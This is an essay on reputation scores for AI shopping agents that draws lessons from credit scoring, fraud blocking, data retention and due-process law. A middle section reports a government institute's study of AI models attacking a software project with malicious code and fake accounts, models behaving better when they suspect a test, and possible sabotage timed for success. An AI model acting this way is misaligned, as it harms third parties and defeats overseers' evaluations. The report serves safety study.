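An American with a credit card can add someone else, often a spouse or child, to the account as an "authorised user". This person doesn't owe the bill, but the account generally appears on their credit report too. In the 2000s companies began selling authorised-user status to strangers, a practice known as piggybacking. The customer paid a fee, a cardholder added them to an old account with a good payment history, and the customer's score rose because of the cardholder's past payments.

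*Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) simulated the effect for the Federal Reserve. People with the lowest scores gained about 7 to 10 points on the Federal Reserve's own scale from 0 to 100. People with short or thin files stood to benefit most.

Fair Isaac's first response, quoted in The Credit Scoring Site's *A bleak account*, was to announce in June 2007 that the next version of the score, FICO 08, would ignore authorised-user accounts altogether. That would have hurt people who shared a card honestly, especially wives. *A Change in the FICO Scoring System Seals the Gap* (2007) cites a survey in which 61% of authorised users were women. Regulation B also requires lenders to consider accounts that spouses share, but lenders usually reported all authorised users without identifying spouses.

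In 2008 Fair Isaac reversed its decision to drop authorised user accounts from its scores. In *Fair Isaac Innovation Will Restore Authorized User Accounts*, the company put the number of legitimate authorised users at more than 50 million and promised to limit the effect of tampering through a patent-pending method that it didn't describe. The reversal may have helped lenders too, since Avery and colleagues found that dropping these accounts could make scores less predictive.

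An operator could similarly rent out its agent's good record by letting another company's software use the agent's name and signing key. If a scorer responded by ignoring every shared identity, it would repeat Fair Isaac's mistake, because services like BrowserBase have legitimate reasons to put many customers behind one name.

Carter, in *Reputation Is a Living Record of Trust*, predicts that a universal reputation score would create an industry for gaming it "within a quarter". Carter, who runs a company that sells identity and trust technology for AI, would rather give agents evidence they can weigh in context. But people can also game detailed records. ERC-8004 has no universal score, yet many of its reviews look coordinated.

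Adapting to a score does no harm if the easiest way to raise it is to behave better, as when an operator starts signing its agent's requests. But the scorer may struggle to distinguish better behavior from gaming the score. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, notes that an attacker fooling a model and a person following advice on how to get a better decision both try to change the result by altering as little as possible.

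### When lenders stop looking at anything else

A bank that will hold a mortgage until the borrower repays it has good reason to look beyond the credit score. A loan officer might find out that the applicant's job is about to end, or that the appraiser has inflated the value of the house. A bank that plans to sell the loan has less reason to investigate, because investors can't verify what the loan officer learned. They pay only for what the bank reports, such as the score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value.

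Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied US subprime mortgages made between 1997 and 2006, as banks sold more and more of them. According to the 2009 draft, the credit score and loan-to-value ratio explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, by which time lenders had largely stopped using other information.

The researchers then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. It predicted too few defaults, and the shortfall grew as banks sold a larger share of their loans. The shortfall was largest for borrowers with low scores, large loans relative to the value of the house, or little paperwork, for whom a loan officer's judgement had mattered most. This could happen without any change to the scoring formula because, among people with the same score, lenders were now approving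 some whom a careful loan officer would have turned away.

Falling house prices can't fully explain the error, because the model already predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising. When the researchers allowed for price changes and kept refitting the model to newer loans, about half of the error remained, so the effect is large but smaller than the raw comparison suggests.

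A shop could make the same mistake with agents if it subscribes to a trust score and then dismisses the staff who review unusual orders. Fraudulent orders that the staff would have caught now go through if the agent placing them has a high score. The score may also become less accurate, because it was computed partly from the staff's findings.

A policy can also change what an entry means. During the pandemic, lenders let many American homeowners pause their mortgage payments, and credit reports treated them as if they were still paying. Pausing was often sensible, but "paid as agreed" no longer meant that the lender had received any money. eMarketer's *Fed issues warning on credit scoring system post pandemic* (2021) reports that the scores of homeowners who paused rose by 14 points on average, compared with 7 for borrowers who hadn't paused.

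### When a score helps to cause what it predicts

A lender that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such a prediction performative because acting on it changes the outcome.

Suppose 8% of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate. The lender charges more interest when it predicts more risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.2 points to the actual default rate. If the lender predicts 8%, then 9.6% will default. After retraining its model on the new data, it predicts 9.6%, and 9.92% default. After a few more rounds the prediction settles at 10%, and 10% of the borrowers default.

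Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point, because retraining no longer changes the model. The prediction is now exactly right on average, but a fifth of the defaults happened only because the lender acted on it. Checking predictions against outcomes can't reveal this. The lender would have to offer some of the borrowers the ordinary rate and see how many defaulted.

Retraining doesn't always produce stable predictions. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points to the default rate, the predictions would keep climbing until everyone defaulted. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if outcomes respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

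A stable prediction doesn't necessarily have the smallest errors either. The 10% prediction has an average squared error of 0.09. A lender that predicted 0% and charged everyone the ordinary rate would have an error of 0.08, even though 8% of its borrowers would default, because outcomes are easier to predict when fewer borrowers default.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however strongly the predictions affect outcomes, but that accurate predictions are often undesirable. A scorer therefore can't fully answer a complaint by pointing to its accuracy.

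This differs from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to fail once people aim at it, because none of the borrowers in the example tried to influence their score. An honest agent could enter the same loop if a low score led shops to impose extra checks, the checks made its orders time out, and the scorer counted the timeouts as failures. Sharif's draft contains a version of this loop, since a lower spending limit leads to more blocked orders and each blocked order lowers the score.

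An extra check can also make an agent look safer than it is, because if the check stops a thief, the agent's record shows no theft. Scorers could reduce both errors by recording which orders faced extra checks and analysing those separately.

### A score built for something else

Credit bureaus collect data mainly for lenders, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act also lets employers check an applicant's credit report with the applicant's written permission. In 2010 a TransUnion official told Oregon legislators that the company had no research showing a correlation between a person's credit report and their job performance or likelihood of committing fraud. Jeremy Bernerth and colleagues (2012) later found that employees with higher credit scores received somewhat better performance ratings. The scores did not predict misconduct, which many employers hope the check will reveal.

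Banning a weak signal can hurt the people the ban is meant to help. Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson found that Black job seekers were less likely to find work after US states restricted employers' credit checks. They attribute this to employers relying more on interviews and other signals, which were noisier for Black applicants.

Medical debt is a milder case of the same problem. A hospital bill often reflects an accident or a dispute with an insurer, so it is a weaker sign of how someone handles a loan than an unpaid credit card bill is. In 2014 the CFPB found that people with mostly medical debts in collection repaid other debts about as well as people who scored 10 points higher. For those who had paid off their medical debts, the gap was as large as 22 points. That year Fair Isaac announced a new score that would ignore paid collections and give less weight to unpaid medical ones.

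The three national bureaus have since stopped reporting medical collections that are paid, less than a year old or under $500. In January 2025 the CFPB adopted a rule to remove medical debt from the reports lenders use. In July a federal judge in Texas struck it down at the joint request of the CFPB, which had new leadership, and the industry groups that had sued. Some states have their own bans, but in October 2025 the CFPB said the FCRA overrides such laws. Whether a larger medical debt counts against someone therefore depends on their state, on how the courts view the CFPB's position, and on which version of a score their lender buys.

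An agent's score may be even harder to carry from one use to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes tasks partly by whether anyone can check the result and undo it. Drafting an email is easy to reverse, but making a financial trade isn't. A hospital that admitted an agent because of its score from 10,000 successful headphone orders would have evidence that the agent's payments go through, but not that it can keep patients' records private. Scorers could state the purpose they have tested each score for, which would give an operator refused for a different purpose a specific ground for complaint.

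### The same name on a different agent

An operator can change an agent's conduct by replacing its model, rewriting its instructions or giving it a new tool. The headphones agent might have a spotless record when its operator adds the instruction "complete the purchase even if the site objects", and it would still look like the same agent to the shop.

Recent tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, give some idea of how much a new model can matter. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity exercise in July. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but no harm resulted.

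The institute then built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how often other models would do something similar. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the usual reason when a model did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
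|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

These rates come from hacking exercises with the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so they don't predict how the same models would behave in a shop. But they show that a model's conduct can change greatly when its name changes only slightly. The rate fell from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and rose from 0% to 7% between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A trust score carried over unchanged would have been far too low for Mythos 5.1 and too high for GPT-5.6 Sol.

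Hood's draft counts time in service in an agent's favour, but its list of what goes into behavioural history omits model changes. Technical evidence of what software an agent runs would reveal some of these changes but miss others, because many agents use a model over the internet, and the model's provider can replace it without altering the operator's code.

A sale of the operator can have the same effect. In 2020 the developer of The Great Suspender, a browser extension with more than two million users, sold it to an unnamed buyer. Google removed the extension in February 2021 because it contained malware. The buyer had acquired the extension's name, reviews and existing installations, none of which reflected the buyer's own conduct. A buyer can also take over an AI agent's operator by buying its shares, which leaves even the registered company the same. A scorer would notice only if it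 required operators to report a change of control.

### Models that suspect a test

If a new version has no record of its own, a scorer could test it before giving it a score, but the AISI results are a warning about this too. In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended and respects limits). The newer Claude models, which misbehaved far less, raised it much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether these models behave better in general or mainly when they suspect a test. Both explanations could be partly true. Anthropic and the institute disagree about which is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

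A high score based on such a test might reflect the ability to recognise tests. If shops rewarded high scores, operators would choose the models that got them, and scorers could favour models that were good at spotting tests without anyone intending it.

Low rates of misconduct can also mislead when a model holds back for practical reasons. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm an attack would do, so it might behave worse where the obstacles are smaller. In a separate case study, UK AISI warns that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when they are confident of success, and that its own methods might not catch this.

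Asking a model what it would do isn't a reliable substitute for observing what it does. The researchers replayed the July incident in a simulation and added as many as 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more of this information the notes contained, the more often the model said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

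Records of real orders have an advantage here, because an agent at a checkout has less reason to suspect a test. A scorer could also place its own test orders through ordinary shops, so they looked like any other purchase. But a new version of an agent needs time to build its own record, and in the meantime the scorer has to decide what to do with the old version's record.

### How much history should a new version inherit?

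Suppose an agent has failed 20 of its 1,000 orders, and a shop refuses any agent with a failure rate above 4%. The operator then installs a new model that fails on 10% of orders. If the new version inherits the full record, it will handle about 330 orders and fail about 33 of them before the combined rate passes 4%.

If the new version inherits nothing, the shop will detect the problem much sooner, but it will also refuse a good version after a single failure in its first 20 orders.

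A scorer could instead count the old record at a tenth of its weight, as if it were 100 orders with two failures. The bad version would then typically exceed the limit after about 33 orders. A good version with one failure in its first 20 orders would have a combined rate of 3 in 120, or 2.5%, so the shop would still accept it.

How much weight an agent's past record deserves depends on how much the agent has changed. A corrected spelling mistake in its instructions might justify carrying over nearly all of the record, and a new model from a different company very little. The scorer could replay a sample of old tasks with both versions and give the record more weight if the two versions behave alike. It could also consider the operator's previous updates, since ten in a row without trouble would be some evidence that the operator tests them properly.

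An operator's record of paying its bills, answering complaints and giving its real name has little to do with the model, so it should still count after the model is updated. It should count for much less after the company is sold, when the people who earned that record may have left.

Any discount that a software update applies to an agent's past failures should apply equally to its past successes. If an update reduced only the weight of failures, operators would release a new version whenever their agents had performed badly. The rule could allow an exception if the operator can show that it has fixed a particular fault, such as one that made its agent flood websites with requests.

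### How long should a bad mark count?

Credit law sets time limits on bad marks whether or not the borrower has changed. Under section 605 of the FCRA, credit bureaus must drop most negative information from reports after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten. For a debt that a lender has written off or sent to a collector, the seven years begin 180 days after the borrower first fell behind, so selling the debt doesn't restart the period. Criminal convictions have no limit. The limits also don't apply to reports for loans or life insurance of $150,000 or more, or for jobs that pay at least $75,000 a year.

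David Musto (2004) followed Americans whose bankruptcies credit bureaus had removed from their files after ten years. Their scores jumped, and lenders gave them more credit cards and higher limits. In the longer run, they defaulted more and their scores fell. The old bankruptcies had still carried useful information, and some lenders lost money without it.

A rule change in Sweden left some people's defaults on file longer than those of otherwise similar people. Using records of pawnshop borrowers, Marieke Bos, Emily Breza and Andres Liberman (2018) estimated that an extra year with a bad record cut employment by 3 percentage points and yearly earnings by about $1,000. The harm fell disproportionately on the more creditworthy past defaulters. Swedish employers can check credit records, so a mark made for lenders was keeping people out of work.

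Chile tried deletion on a much larger scale in 2012, when it made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, about a fifth of the adult population. Liberman and three co-authors found that lenders could no longer tell these people from borrowers who had never defaulted, and began to treat the two groups more alike. People who now looked safer borrowed 11.8% more, while those who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less. The riskier-looking group accounted for more of the lending, so total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Among people who had never defaulted, the costs that lenders predicted rose most for poorer people with short credit histories.

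Small, honest operators could lose business if a scorer deleted bad marks too freely. Suppose payments fail on 1% of orders from 900 new agents with clean records, and on 11% of orders from 100 agents with a bad mark. If the scorer deletes the marks, a shop can't tell the two groups apart and sees an average failure rate of 2%. A shop that accepts no more than 1.5% will refuse all 1,000 agents, including the 900 with clean records.

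Musto's result gives less support to long retention for agents than for people. A borrower is the same person ten years after a bankruptcy, but an operator that releases a new version every four months will have released 21 in seven years. A report that the first version misread prices is almost useless by then. It may be useless after the second version, if replaying the same tasks shows the fault is gone. A fixed period also suits some operators better than others, because an agent that handles thousands of orders a day produces more evidence of improvement in a week than one with few orders does in a year. A scorer could let marks for faults fade with the number of clean orders since, as well as with time.

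Fraud by the operator is different because a new model doesn't make a dishonest company honest. If the scorer has good evidence that the operator was responsible for deliberate theft, the mark should stay on the operator's record across versions for much longer.

Short retention can also protect repeat offenders. If a scorer deletes every mark after 90 days, an operator that steals from a shop every 100 days will have a clean file before each theft. To give only first offenders a fresh start, the scorer could hide an expired mark from shops but keep it for, say, two years, and restore it if the operator commits a similar offence. But if the original mark was false, a second false report would restore it, so the operator needs to be able to dispute a mark even after it has stopped affecting the score.

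## Who pays when a trustworthy agent is refused?

Even when a trust score correctly estimates the risk of a bad order, a shop can end up refusing hundreds of honest agents, because one bad order costs it far more than a good order earns. The agents' operators and users bear most of the losses from those refusals.

### The shop's arithmetic

Suppose a shop earns g dollars on a good order and loses L dollars on a bad one. If p is the chance that an agent is good, accepting its order earns the shop p × g − (1 − p) × L dollars on average, which is positive only if p is above L/(L + g).

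With g at $2 and L at $100, the bar is 100/102, or 98.0%. If the shop accepted 1,000 agents that are each 97% likely to be good, it would expect to earn $1,940 on 970 good orders and lose $3,000 on 30 bad ones. Refusing them all would save it $1,060 and turn away 970 good agents.

If each of those 970 refusals costs the operator or user $5, in lost commission or time spent finding another shop, the total harm is $4,850, which the shop has no reason to consider. If the shop had to pay this cost, h, for every good agent it refused, its bar would fall to L/(L + g + h), or 93.5%, and it would accept all 1,000 agents.

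But bad agents also hurt people other than the shop, such as the cardholder who spends an evening on the phone after a thief's agent uses a stolen card. If each bad agent does these people t dollars of harm, the bar becomes (L + t)/(L + t + g + h).

| Costs that count | Bar |
|---|---|
| The shop's own profit and loss | 98.0% |
| Also $5 for each good agent refused | 93.5% |
| Also $50 of harm to outsiders for each bad agent | 95.5% |
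| The same, but with $250 of harm to outsiders | 98.0% |

Refusing agents that are 97% likely to be good becomes the better policy overall once the harm to outsiders exceeds about $126 per bad agent.

The $5 depends on what other shops do. If most of them use the same scorer and similar minimums, the traveller can't easily go elsewhere, and each refusal does more harm.

### The mistakes a shop never sees

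A shop can't see which of its refusals were wrong. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the "label", here good or bad, exists only for the cases that someone selected. Blattner and Nelson could look at rejected mortgage applicants' other debts, but a shop usually has no other record to check.

One solution is to accept some cases at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have refused. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants it had accepted in the usual way. Nobody knows how many of the 18,047 refused applicants would have repaid.

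A lender can't judge all applicants by the ones it accepted, but the random sample's 66% default rate looks too high. Even if every refused applicant had defaulted, the rate for accepted and refused applicants together would have been only 58%. The sample must have been riskier for some other reason, perhaps because Monedo took it at a different time.

Lenders without a random sample can use "reject inference", which means guessing whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. One common version assumes that all of them would have defaulted, which makes every past refusal look correct. In simulations, a more careful method by Kozodoi and colleagues recovered only about a quarter of the performance that a model lost because these outcomes were missing.

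Payment companies can continuously let through a random sample of the payments they would otherwise block. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payment company Stripe, Manapat gives an invented example of a system that lets through a random 5% of the 100,000 payments it would normally block. If 1,000 of those 5,000 payments are legitimate, about 20,000 of the 100,000 probably are too. Manapat recommends sampling more payments near the threshold, where the system is least certain, and very few with the worst scores.

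Stripe reports in *How we built it* that its system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Roughly one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. Out of a million payments, then, Stripe would block about 1,000 legitimate ones, and about 1,000 would be fraudulent. Even if it caught all the fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

Random acceptance lets bad activity in, as Tocker points out in *Virtual Control Group* (2022), and this costs money. For the 1,000 agents above, each acceptance would cost the shop $1.06 on average. The shop would need about 5,000 orders, costing roughly $5,300, to estimate the share of good agents to within half a percentage point. A scorer could spread the sample and its cost over many shops.

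Without such a sample, a new fraud detector keeps the blind spots of the old one. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tests a detector built on a language model, but only on 16,140 payments that earlier filters had allowed, so the results can't show whether it would have approved any good payments that those filters blocked.

Refusing too many people can even cost the lender money. Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Expanding Credit Access*, worked with a South African lender whose managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. After staff refused a borderline applicant, a computer sometimes told them, at random, to approve the loan. Staff obeyed only 53% of the time, because their pay gave them a reason to avoid risk. The study covered 787 refused applicants, according to the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action.

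The extra loans appear to have been profitable, though less so than the lender's usual ones. Six to twelve months later, applicants the computer had picked for approval had higher incomes, were more likely to have kept their jobs, and were less likely to have gone hungry. They also reported more depression and stress. The lender charged about 200% interest a year, so it could afford far more defaults than the headphones shop, but its approval standard was still too strict.

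### Who pays when a credit report is wrong

Lenders pay for credit reports, and they fear a missing debt more than a false one. The shop example helps explain why. Catching a bad agent is worth $100 to the shop, while clearing a good one is worth $2. There are many more good agents, so clearing all 970 would still be worth $1,940. But the shop notices only the bad orders that get through, so it is likely to complain to its scorer only about bad agents that were cleared, not about good agents that were refused.

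A borrower with an error in her credit report has little commercial influence on the bureau. She can't move to a competitor, because the lender chooses whose report to buy. Her dispute is free, so it brings the bureau work but no income. She gathers the documents and writes the letters in her own time, and pays any higher interest while she waits.

If she sues a careless bureau under the FCRA and wins, her damages are limited to her actual losses, which might be $5 for one refused pair of headphones. Even the $100 to $1,000 available for a knowing or reckless violation would rarely pay for a lawsuit, so a bureau that loses must also cover her lawyer's reasonable fees.

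There are several limits on these claims:

- She must sue within two years of discovering the violation, and no later than five years after it happened.
- She can't sue a furnisher for making a false report, only for failing to investigate properly after a bureau passes on her dispute.
- Most courts don't let her sue a lender for failing to send an adverse action notice. They leave that to regulators.
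- She generally can't sue for defamation over information that she learned through the Act's own disclosures, unless someone acted with malice or intended to injure her.
- Since *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, she needs a concrete harm to recover damages in federal court.

The bar on suing over a missing notice would matter most for agents, because it would apply even to people who later found out about their scores.

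In most states, a company operator that sues a seller of credit reports for defamation usually can't win by showing only an honest mistake, because the seller has a "qualified privilege".

### The card industry's list of terminated merchants

For a business, the closest thing to a very bad trust score is a listing on MATCH, Mastercard's list of merchants whose card processing has ended for reasons such as fraud. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires every acquirer, the bank that handles a merchant's card payments, to check the list before signing a merchant. If the relationship later ends and the bank has reason to believe one of 11 conditions applies, it must add the merchant within five days. One condition is that customers' banks have reversed more than 1.5% of the merchant's transactions and the reversed transactions total at least $5,000.

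The entry lasts five years and can name up to five owners, so it can also affect their next business. Another bank may still accept a listed merchant, so the listing isn't formally a ban.

One of the 11 conditions is identity theft, so the list can include a victim's name. Mastercard warns the next bank that the real person may not know about the earlier account, and advises extra checks. The failed identity check in Sharif's draft is similar, except that a MATCH entry for identity theft has its own code, so the next bank can see that the named business may be innocent.

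Mastercard gives only two grounds for removal from the list. The bank can report that it added the merchant by mistake, or a merchant listed for breaking data-security rules can show that it now complies. The bank must answer a merchant's removal request within 30 days but doesn't have to agree to it. The list's rules provide no appeal to an independent body.

A bank that fails to list a merchant on MATCH risks a penalty from Mastercard and may lose a case brought by the merchant's next bank. A bank also risks a penalty if it leaves false data uncorrected, but the rules don't compensate the merchant. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, describes a bank that admitted it had misidentified transactions as unauthorised and restored the accounts, but the MATCH entries stayed until someone documented the mismatch.

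In *Table Steaks v. First Premier Bank, N.A.* (2002), the South Dakota Supreme Court recounts how a Colorado restaurant won damages over an earlier version of the list. In June 1994, on the weekend of a pool tournament, Table Steaks found that its terminal was refusing customers' cards. Four days later its bank, First Premier, said it had ended the service and put the restaurant on the list. The bank did this because of 12 charges on one customer's two cards, which may have been stolen. Nobody had told the restaurant about the suspected fraud, and Mastercard's own system had approved the charges.

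Mastercard had told First Premier to either accept liability for all future fraud at the restaurant or drop it and list it. Like the shop, a bank earns little on each sale compared with what fraud could cost it, and First Premier dropped the restaurant. The restaurant's agreement to process Discover cards ended too. It didn't find a willing bank until November 1997, and then only with a guarantor. First Premier formally asked Mastercard to remove the entry, but Mastercard refused, and the restaurant stayed on the list until July 2000.

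The court upheld a verdict of $259,000, of which Mastercard owed $100,000. Most of the award was for "tortious interference", which means unjustifiably damaging someone's business relationships. The elements of this claim, as the court listed them, don't include a false statement, so an operator could try it against a scorer that defends a score of 0.31 as mere opinion. But the court asked only whether a jury could reasonably have reached this verdict. Also, nobody had produced a signed contract that allowed the bank to end the service at will, and a merchant or operator that had signed one might lose.

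### Harm from malicious agents

Shops and websites have good reason to be wary of AI agents. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC had earlier forecast that most groups of attackers would use such models.

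If attacks like these raised the share of bad agents in the example from 3% to 6%, each agent would be 94% likely to be good. That is still above the 93.5% bar for accepting agents, which takes into account harm to refused agents but not harm to outsiders. If each bad agent did just $10 of harm to outsiders, refusing every agent would be the better policy overall.

However, the NCSC's evidence is about break-ins, not purchases, so it supports a website limiting what an unknown agent can connect to more than it supports a shop refusing an order for headphones. The NCSC also found that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The security company Sophos (2026) similarly found that AI was speeding up familiar attacks more than producing new ones. A website that fixes its vulnerabilities reduces the harm from bad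 agents without turning away any good ones.

### Making the scorer pay

Lawmakers could make scorers liable for wrongful refusals, but they would have to define "wrongful" carefully. A scorer that correctly reported a 97% chance for each of the 1,000 agents is not at fault when the shop refuses them, because the shop chose the bar. Liability works better for identifiable errors, such as blaming the headphones agent for a stranger's scraping, or keeping the report after the operator has disproved it. If scorers had to pay only for scores that were too low, they could protect themselves by raising everyone's score. Lawmakers would therefore also need to make them liable to shops for carelessly high scores.

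The scorer could pay the operator a fixed fee, say $50, for each upheld dispute. This would be much cheaper to administer than a lawsuit, and it would compensate the operator for its time and give the scorer a reason to prevent errors. But a scorer that judged its own disputes would save $50 each time it rejected one, so someone else would have to decide them. The fee also shouldn't be due just because a website failed to answer a dispute, or operators could make money by disputing true reports.

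The scorer could charge the $50 to the website that made the false report. This would discourage careless reports, but reporting is voluntary, and some websites would stop.

### Bonds and insurance

An operator could instead post a bond to cover part of the shop's loss. A bond that paid $36 for a bad order would lower L from $100 to $64 and the bar to just under 97%, so the shop would accept all 1,000 agents.

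An operator with 1,000 orders open at once might have to set aside $36,000, which is easier for a large company than for a student. Someone also has to decide whether an order was bad, and a false report would now lose the operator money as well as damage its reputation. Under the ERC-8004 proposal, validators could similarly put up money that they would lose for a bad check. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that, as of May 2026, the registry for these checks was not yet running on any of the three main networks it studied.

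Insurance would tie up less money. The shop loses $1.06 on average when it accepts one of the 1,000 agents, so a payment of $1.10 per order would make accepting them slightly profitable. An honest operator should be glad to pay $1.10 to avoid a $5 loss. The payments would also cover the shop's losses from bad operators, though they wouldn't keep those operators out.

An insurer would want to charge risky operators more, so it would have to score them too, and it would make its own errors. But it would have a reason to look for good agents that others had misjudged, because it could profit from insuring them. Its main difficulty would be that many agents can fail at once. If a popular model behaved badly after an update, thousands of operators might file claims in the same week, so the insurer would need large reserves or a cap on payouts.

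### Limiting the loss instead of refusing

Sharif's draft gives agents with lower scores smaller spending limits. This caps the worst loss, but it doesn't necessarily make their orders worth accepting. If a shop limits an agent to orders a tenth of the usual size, g falls to $0.20 and L to $10, and the bar is still 98.0%. Small orders help mainly by letting the shop learn about the agent while risking less money.

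A limit lowers the bar only if it cuts the loss by a larger percentage than it cuts the profit. Suppose the shop made an unproven agent's customer collect the headphones in person and show identification. If that cut L to $60 and left g at $2, the bar would be 96.8%, and all 1,000 agents would pass. The honest customers would still be inconvenienced by having to travel to the shop.

An extra check can do the same. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) reports on a large app that flagged 12,474 payments as suspicious over three months and asked customers to verify their payment method instead of refusing the payments. Of these, 7,612 passed, and only 12 led to chargebacks. Some fraud victims may not have complained, but the app would evidently have lost thousands of good payments if it had refused everything it flagged. Nobody reported how many of the 4,862 payments that failed the check were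 also legitimate. An agent might fail such a check because its user was asleep.

*AgentValve* proposes limiting total losses when agents pay other agents for services. Each agent states how much it is willing to risk on others it trusts, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these trust links, or several chains together, has enough unused capacity. The system sets that capacity aside until the buyer gives feedback, then frees it if the feedback is good or neutral and permanently removes it if the feedback is bad.

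Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to a group of fraudsters. Even if the fraudsters invent 10,000 fake agents that vouch for one another, honest agents can lose no more than $20 to them. Fraudsters can also misuse the feedback by buying from honest agents and then complaining. To limit this, the system lets a buyer gain capacity to use other agents' links only by paying honest sellers and giving them good feedback. If chains have at most four links, each $100 that fraudsters pay honest sellers lets them destroy at most $300 of honest agents' capacity.

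A false complaint could therefore still reduce an honest seller's capacity, and the design gives the seller no way to disprove it. New sellers must also pay a fee to get their first link. The system is a prototype, tested on Ethereum data and simulated attacks. It protects buyers from sellers, so a shop worried about a buyer's agent would need a different version.

Some losses are also hard to cap in advance. Tomašev and colleagues call for stricter limits on liability when an agent's actions are irreversible, such as deleting a database. If a bad agent could do $10,000 of damage that way while g and h stayed at $2 and $5, the bar would be 99.93%, even counting the harm to refused agents.

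## What procedure would suit decisions made in milliseconds?

A shop can't hold a hearing before each order, but a scorer can explain a refusal immediately and correct a mistake soon afterwards. American constitutional law has long dealt with how much procedure a decision deserves, and lawyers usually start with the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man who lost his disability benefits.

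### The three factors in *Mathews*

Eldridge had received benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote that it no longer considered him disabled. The agency gave its reasons and invited him to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that it had misdescribed one of his conditions and already had enough evidence. The payments stopped. He could have obtained a hearing afterwards by going through earlier stages of review, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before the payments stopped.

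The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest, meaning what the person stands to lose
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far more procedure would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure

Eldridge lost by six votes to two. Disability benefits didn't depend on financial need, so losing them was usually less serious than losing welfare, for which the Court had required a prior hearing in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The decision to end disability benefits depended mostly on medical reports, which officials can assess on paper. Hearings for everyone would also cost money that might otherwise go to people who deserved benefits.

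The ruling gives little support to a scorer that wants to skip procedure altogether. Eldridge had notice, reasons and a chance to reply before the payments stopped, and a representative could have read his whole file. If he had won later, he would have received every missed payment. The operator of the headphones agent gets no notice, and nobody will pay it for lost orders.

The majority judged the procedure by how it worked in most cases. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the whole family had to sleep in one bed. A procedure for refused orders could similarly suit most shoppers but fail a blind customer who has no other way to buy.

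### Why scholars apply the test to private scorers

In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) accept that constitutional due process doesn't bind credit bureaus. They argue that values such as accuracy, transparency and participation should still guide how the law treats scorers, because scores affect whether people can borrow, work or find a home. They add that the bureaus' business depends heavily on government support for housing finance.

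That last argument is weaker for agent scorers, which have no comparable support. But a mistaken refusal does the same damage whoever makes it, and an operator can't choose a shop's scorer, just as Eldridge couldn't choose his state agency. The third factor, however, should cover the scorer's costs and the losses that bad agents cause to shops and outsiders, instead of the government's budget.

Citron and Pasquale propose different rights at each stage of scoring. People could inspect and dispute the data, and learn who supplied it. The calculation would normally be public, but experts would review it confidentially where a trade secret deserved protection. The scorer would tell people whenever it sent their score to someone. Scoring systems used for jobs, insurance or health care would need licences and audits. A busy agent's score would be used thousands of times a day, so a log that its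 operator could consult would work better than a message about each use.

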